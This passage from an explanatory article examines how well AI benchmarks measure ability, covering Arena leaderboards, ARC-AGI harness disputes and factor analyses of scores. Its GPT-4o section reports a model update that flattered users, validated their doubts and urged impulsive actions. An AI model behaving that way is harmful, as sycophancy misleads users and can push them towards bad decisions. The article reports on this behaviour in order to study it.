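Singh and colleagues measured the possible benefit by training three copies of a 7-billion-weight model. The training differed only in the share of examples from the Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They then compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

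| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly, and the architecture did not change. LMArena objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match those from human votes. The result makes a similar gain on the Arena plausible, but they did not test for one.

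### The Llama 4 entry

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In its announcement, quoted in a reader's comment on the newsletter thezvi, Meta advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. This was not the version people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and complained that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

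The Decoder (2025) reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April, but cautioned that very few points separated many of the models. The experimental version also dropped when Arena's later analysis adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting, so at least part of its success seems to have come from the way it wrote. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

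Training a model to please voters tunes it to the test, as does training it on problems that resemble GSM8K. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after its release.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

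Style control has since become the default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records further changes. Since May, the ranking has included votes from ordinary conversations that the site turns into comparisons partway through. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to, so the calculation now corrects for both biases. In June, Arena added a separate leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools. It ranks them using signs such as whether people download the resulting files or have to ask again.

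The top models in the main text ranking now have very similar scores. In the standings for 23 to 29 November, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 published in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and the tenth model had 1501. A model with a 26-point lead over another wins about 54% of comparisons between them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored within one point of two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

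In the ranking for building web pages, Claude Fable 5.2 came first and neither of the two earlier models was in the top ten. OpenAI had four models in the top ten for web pages but none for text. Both rankings come from people's votes, so a model's place depends heavily on what people ask it to do. A near-tie in general conversation may simply mean that most conversations are too easy to separate the best models.

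### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

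During post-training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. Other changes concerned the model's memory of earlier conversations and its use of more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

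Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. The users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

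Users' approval in the trial was probably genuine, and the A/B test may have measured it correctly. The mistake was to treat that approval as evidence that the new version was better for them. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may think less of it after a week of flattery, or after acting on bad advice.

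OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release, partly through feedback from users. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

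The update changed the model's manner towards users, which is why the early ratings improved or at least looked favourable. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the model had become better or worse at mathematics or coding. OpenAI has not published the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to how much an AI system helps with work. The 19% slowdown that the *International AI Safety Report* describes (confidence interval 2% to 39%) comes from a randomised trial that METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%,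 and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The programmers' belief may help explain why they used the tools, but it was wrong even about the direction of the effect. The trial did not test whether the models could do the tasks alone. A model can write correct code and still slow down an expert who has to explain the task, wait for the code and check it.

That slowdown no longer describes the present well. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new participants, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

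The true gain was probably larger, because the trial tended to lose the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR concluded that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much. In its progress report for February 2026, METR was more definite about the direction, writing that newer models bring "material acceleration".

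With the trial no longer reliable, METR also turned to a survey of May 2026, in which the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the survey and the trial measured different things. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

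## ARC-AGI: tests of unfamiliar problems and the part played by the test setup

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to test whether a system can solve problems unlike any it has seen. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat every human at Go and still be unable to learn a simpler game. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at an unfamiliar task, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

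ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to let objects fall as if pulled by gravity, or to delete everything except the largest shape. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how this design limits the use of memorised answers. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the solution to one does not solve another. Each comes with too few examples for a model to learn a pattern statistically. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects and geometry. Official scores come from puzzles that developers cannot see.

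### How the first two versions fell

The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models became far larger over the next four years but still did poorly on the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the benchmarks, explains this by arguing that models that answer without first reasoning in writing can only recall and blend patterns from their training data.

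Two methods then raised the scores, and neither requires a new architecture. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, where the model is trained further on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 made progress by writing a chain of thought.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. The foundation tested them on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable. In May 2025 o3 scored 3%, according to Chollet and colleagues' paper introducing the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026, GPT-6 at 95.0% in September and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

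The foundation suspects that some of this increase comes from an indirect form of contamination. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The hidden puzzles are then no longer unfamiliar, even though none has leaked. As evidence, the foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet it wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The model had clearly learned from ARC-AGI material, though the test doesn't show how much of its score depended on it.

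### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player must experiment, infer the likely goal and plan how to reach it.

The designers tried to prevent players from succeeding through familiar solutions or luck. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Two games counted as too similar if a single program that solved both needed at most half as much code as two separate programs. Each game has at least six levels, and the designers ran up to a million random moves to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

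The scoring rule applies Chollet's idea of efficiency by counting actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for one level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>, capped at 1.

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets (10/20)<sup>2</sup>, or 25%. If it needs 100 actions, it gets 1%. If it needs only five, it still gets 100%, because of the cap. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight than early ones. A system that scores 25% may therefore have solved all the levels with twice as many moves as a person, rather than solving only a quarter of them.

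The score also depends on which human baseline is used. At launch, The Decoder reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median number of actions among players who completed the level, which is easier to match. Suppose the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 15. An AI that needs 20 would score 25% against the second-best player and 56% against the median. ARC Prize does not say there whether its official scores also use the median.

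### From under 1% to 100%

By the launch, people given no instructions had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%.

The foundation then studied 160 recordings of two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models often identified what a single action did but failed to work out from these effects how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by the sixth step that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container first to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks,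 and wasted its moves on that theory.

Scores rose quickly over the following months, although these mistakes had looked like a general weakness in learning from experience. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds another possible explanation, that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public and may have trained it on similar games.

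A private set of puzzle games called Witness gives this suspicion some support. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, considers this pattern typical of a model trained on games of the same genre, but the test cannot show what training data Anthropic used.

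In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard test setup and 99.9% in another. At its maximum reasoning effort in the second setup, it used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that an AI able to solve the games would still need many more actions than a person.

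### What the model keeps between moves

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from two harnesses, which differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve the game and carries forward any notes the model saves, but not the private reasoning the model produced before its move. If a model works out at move 30 that a door opens only while a block rests on a switch, it can use that rule at move 31 only if it recorded the rule in its notes or can work it out again.

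The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's maker offers to its customers. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between moves in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score from 7.8% to 38.3% by retaining the model's reasoning and using compaction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar differences for two other models.

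| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In each row the same model takes the same kind of test, so the gain cannot come from a new architecture or new training. Much of the apparent inability to learn the games came from a missing component, a lasting memory.

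ARC Prize's results at different levels of reasoning effort support the same conclusion. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. With reasoning off, the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's benefit in that case probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

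In the standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score with a little reasoning. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the runs with the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time, as one would expect if the model no longer had to rediscover what it had already worked out.

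Earlier models seem to have lacked more than memory. In the standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model was much better at the games under the same restriction. In tests with Duke University, the older Opus 4.6 used a harness written by hand for a known game, and scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. This does not conflict with the Provider Adapter result, because the handwritten harness contained a strategy for particular games and the Provider Adapter contains none.

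### The dispute over the fair test

ARC Prize designed its standard harness to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers who build software around it. Chollet argues that a generally intelligent system should solve a new task alone, as ordinary people do with these games. A shared interface also makes comparisons between companies cleaner.

OpenAI replied that benchmark results always depend on the technical setup as well as the model, even when the setup is the standard one. It ran its test through its current developer interface, where the memory features are ordinary settings. The Decoder reports a further complaint that ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already had, which would mean the standard setup was not neutral either.

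Chollet conceded part of this. He would still exclude harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. But he accepted general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use, provided the settings and the cost are clearly reported. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes their scores harder to compare. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

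The standard harness is better for ranking models because it keeps the surrounding software the same. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% when the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra scored 62.7%.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were just thinking and don't have to rely on notes. It is also the better test of the claim that language models cannot learn such games at all, since a system that plays them well refutes that claim whichever part supplies the memory. Such a result would not show that the network could do it alone.

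Results from more powerful harnesses are less directly comparable with human results. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and execute code. For a maze with moving guards, Astra built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its tools. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the standard harness but cleared every level in one built by Nvidia.

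ARC Prize concludes that Astra is a step change in what leading models can do and meaningful progress towards generalisation. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in a statement OpenAI published at launch that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The foundation does not conclude that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. None of these conclusions is about the model's architecture, which cannot be determined from the scores.

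### Small systems and the 2026 competition

A high score on ARC-AGI-1 does not require a general system. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights that only solves grid puzzles. Its vocabulary is ten colours and four layout markers. Training it from scratch and running the test took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles when allowed two answers to each, but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2.

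The researchers tailored the model to the puzzles in several ways. They gave it the row and column of each cell, which a plain sequence of colours would obscure. They trained it on recoloured, rotated and enlarged copies of puzzles so it could not rely on a particular colour or direction. Training it to predict four cells ahead instead of one raised the score from about 70% to 76%. The training data included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers to be scored. The system's efficiency, as Chollet defines it, is hard to judge because its designers supplied much of its knowledge of the puzzles.

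Competitors have since done much better on ARC-AGI-2 with systems that run without an internet connection. ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (Gerer, 2026). The previous year's winner had scored about 24%. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, a score nobody had reached before.

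In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, Tufa Labs came first with 72.56%, and Chen was 1.4 points behind. Faisal reports that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Alexis Fox and colleagues won a separate contest for research papers with an entry that again dealt with memory. They gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search the record with code. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

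### Which part of a design earns the score

In June 2025, researchers at Sapient, a company in Singapore, presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with only 27 million weights. They reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 and attributed it to the model's brain-inspired architecture, in which a slow module for planning and a fast one for details take turns updating a shared internal state.

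ARC Prize tested the model on hidden puzzles and then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system at a time. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The first score was impressive for such a small network, and too high for a model that had only memorised the public puzzles.

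In the key experiment, an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the two-module hierarchy, and everything else stayed the same. The transformer scored within about 5 points of the original model, although nobody had tuned it for the task. Even that small difference may not come from the hierarchy, because the original model used more computation.

A less prominent part of the system mattered much more: a loop in which the model feeds its output back in and refines it, up to a set number of times. Allowing a single refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit arose during training. A model trained with many refinements scored over 15 points higher than one trained without them, even when both answered in a single pass.

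The choice of training puzzles also explained a large part of the score. Like Cognizant's model, the Sapient model trained on the worked examples of the evaluation puzzles but never on their hidden answers. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other puzzles from the model's training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from training on the evaluation puzzles' own worked examples.

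The model also depends on a label for each puzzle. When it answers, it receives the new grid and an identification number, but not the worked examples. It must have learned during training which rule belongs to which number, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose number it has never seen. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) describes the same dependence in a related model, whose accuracy fell to zero when the right number was replaced with a blank or random one. Voting among 1,000 answers accounted for almost 11 points of that model's score.

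*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two other ablation studies as showing that the split into two modules is not the main reason for the Sapient model's success. Design still matters, because feeding a network's output back into it is also a design choice, but the score alone could not show which choice mattered. ARC Prize could find out because Sapient had published its code, so the foundation could swap one part and retrain the system. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can do that with Astra or Gemini.

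### Correct answers and the rules behind them

Researchers without access to a model's internals can still ask it how it reached an answer. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute did this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of simpler grid puzzles each built around one basic idea, such as inside and outside. Reasoning models, including o3, had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples through an unintended shortcut, or was wrong.

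When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy. But the rules they stated relied on shortcuts more often than people's rules did, so accuracy alone overstated how humanlike their grasp of the ideas was. When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but many of the rules they stated were still the intended ones. In those cases the models had recognised the idea but failed to apply it, so accuracy alone understated their ability.

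The rule a model states is also behaviour, and it may differ from the rule the model follows, much as people sometimes give reasons that did not influence their choice. Comparing a model's grids with its explanations can show that one is sometimes correct when the other is wrong, but it cannot show which computation produced either.

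## Fifty-six benchmarks compared: whether scores measure the abilities they name

Most benchmarks get far less scrutiny than the ARC-AGI tests, even from the researchers who build them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the papers that introduced 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability.

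The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out unsuitable ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each. The answers depend partly on who read the paper. When experts reviewed 46 of the papers a second time, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

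Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Few chose their questions in a way that supports general conclusions, since only 17.1% drew any at random from a defined range and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't show how well a model would handle larger numbers.

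Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including that benchmark builders should state what their definition leaves out, separately test side skills such as following an output format, keep some questions private, and study whether wrong answers come from a lack of the ability in question. They apply this advice to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable treating it as a measure of logical reasoning, because its problems also require reading comprehension.

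### Agreement between tests

One way to find out what a test measures is to compare it with other tests. Psychologists check whether tests of the same ability agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). They usually measure agreement with a correlation. The rank correlation between two tests is 1 if they rank a group of models in the same order, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

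Here are invented correlations for three tests that behave as their names suggest:

| | Reasoning test A | Reasoning test B | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning test A | 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning test B | 0.85 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1 |

Now suppose that all three tests correlated at 0.85. The two reasoning tests would still agree, but the scores would not show whether they measured reasoning, knowledge, or something broader than either. If the two reasoning tests correlated at only 0.40, at least one might be faulty, or their builders might mean different things by "reasoning".

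Tests can also agree because they share a method. Two multiple-choice tests may rank models alike because some models are good at multiple choice. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several abilities by each of several methods, so that researchers could see whether scores depended more on the ability or the method.

### Fifty-three models on fifty-six benchmarks

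In September 2026, Meera Desai and colleagues published *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and grouped the benchmarks by the ability or trait each was supposed to measure.

The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four no longer separated the best models from the middling ones. On the other four, the rankings depended on whether models wrote their answers in the expected form. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, required a one-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 sampled questions had two-word answers, such as "west north" for a route. Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

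On the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly well, but they agreed about as well with capability benchmarks that had other labels. Reasoning benchmarks could not be separated from knowledge benchmarks, and only summarisation benchmarks were distinct from the rest.

The answers to individual questions led to the same conclusion. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest, first using a single ability score per model and then a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores should predict better if the benchmarks measure different abilities. They improved predictions by 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. The improvement was 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so two tests of "reasoning" differed slightly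 more from each other than from tests of knowledge.

Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Rankings on different tests of bias, or of refusal, were often only weakly correlated. The tests may still be good, since bias can take many forms that need not occur together.

The clearest separation was between refusal benchmarks, which reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise it for declining harmless ones. Models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second. Using separate scores improved these predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pairing. However, a single tendency to refuse could produce both results, and the shared-score method cannot represent two tests whose scores move in opposite directions, so the figure may overstate how distinct the underlying traits are.

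Test method strongly affected the results. One benchmark's rankings for gender bias and racial bias agreed more closely than two benchmarks' rankings for gender bias. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label for the ability tested.

Some benchmarks seem to be mislabelled, such as BBQ, which is meant to test social bias. Developers often report it, and in many recent releases it is the only bias test they report. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

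Another approach is to ignore the labels and examine each question. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) rates how heavily a question draws on each of 18 abilities, such as working memory, and estimates the level of demand at which a model starts to fail. The paper compares this to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which predicts more than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts at unknown heights. A language model rates the questions using rubrics written by experts, so the accuracy of the profiles depends on the accuracy of those ratings.

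### One factor behind many scores

When most tests agree with most others, it is natural to suspect a common cause. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests. In the simplest case there is one factor, and a model's score on test *i* is

*x<sub>i</sub>* = *λ<sub>i</sub>f* + *e<sub>i</sub>*,

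where *f* is the model's value on the factor, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is the loading, or how strongly the test depends on the factor, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is everything peculiar to that test, including error. With scores and factor on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests that each load at 0.9 should correlate at 0.81. If a group of tests correlates more strongly than these products allow, the analysis needs another factor.

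A related method, principal component analysis, finds the single weighted combination of scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. If every pair among *p* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*)/*p* of the total variation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79. The formula gives (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81%, and the measured share was 79.4%. A large first component is therefore another way of describing high correlations, and adds no evidence about what causes them.

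One factor also accounts for most of the variation in other collections of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts its share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70% for another dataset. The figure for human test batteries is typically 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

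The number of smaller factors accompanying the large one is unclear. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60. The count depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

### Ability, size or training

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether the general factor in human test scores corresponds to any single thing inside people. Charles Spearman, who described the factor in 1904, thought it reflected a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small processes and different tests shared some of them. Later critics proposed that separate abilities help each other develop. All of them could accept the factor as a statistical result.

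Benchmark scores might correlate because the models compared differ in size and age. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, in a sample that mixes small old models with large new ones, any two tests on which larger or newer models do better will agree. Scores might also correlate because models learn from overlapping internet text and companies tune them for the same well-known benchmarks. Krakauer suggests that a factor arising from a shared mechanism, such as the transformer architecture, would be closer to a real general ability than one arising from shared data or steady improvement over time.

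Kearns tested the role of model size using 4,395 open models and 19 varied tasks, from spotting sarcasm to evaluating logical formulas. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and it increased with the number of weights. After Kearns subtracted the score that size alone would predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains. The rest could still reflect the scale of training, because models with the same number of weights may have trained on very different amounts of text.

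Kearns also included model size in the factor analysis itself, and found three factors in place of the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. The new analysis also replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves, and this seems to explain most of the change, rather than the inclusion of size, because a version with the curves but without size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Including size did give a better balance between fit and simplicity.

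Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied the same public leaderboard with a statistical model in which performance on each question depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor increased reliably with model size, as did the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. The factors specific to two difficult reasoning benchmarks barely changed with size, so larger models did better on those benchmarks almost entirely because of the general factor.

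Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the part of the score specific to an instruction-following test, and tended to do worse on the part specific to MuSR, a test of looser reasoning. Such tuning normally leaves the architecture unchanged, so models with the same architecture can have different strengths and weaknesses.

Krakauer reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If the transformer architecture alone produced the factor, a change in training should not have weakened it so much. But the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four. Correlations can also fall simply because scores near the top of a test leave little room for models to differ. Zhu's larger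 sample from July 2026 still had a dominant first component, though on different benchmarks.

These studies make it hard to treat the common factor as a pure measure of general ability. None of them varied data, size and architecture separately, so they can't show how much of the factor each cause produces.

### Two tests of validity that disagree

Companies seldom reveal the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The sample was 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different reasoning settings. A model's position on the main factor followed its release date closely. Adjusting for date cut the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was so large that the true reduction could be zero.

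Zhu's main question was whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks done with tools, measure anything distinct. In one test, Zhu looked for a separate factor on which those four benchmarks load. Zhu found none under a rule fixed in advance, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger than those found in random data of the same size.

In the other test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. This gain was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, three factors predicted worse than the average.

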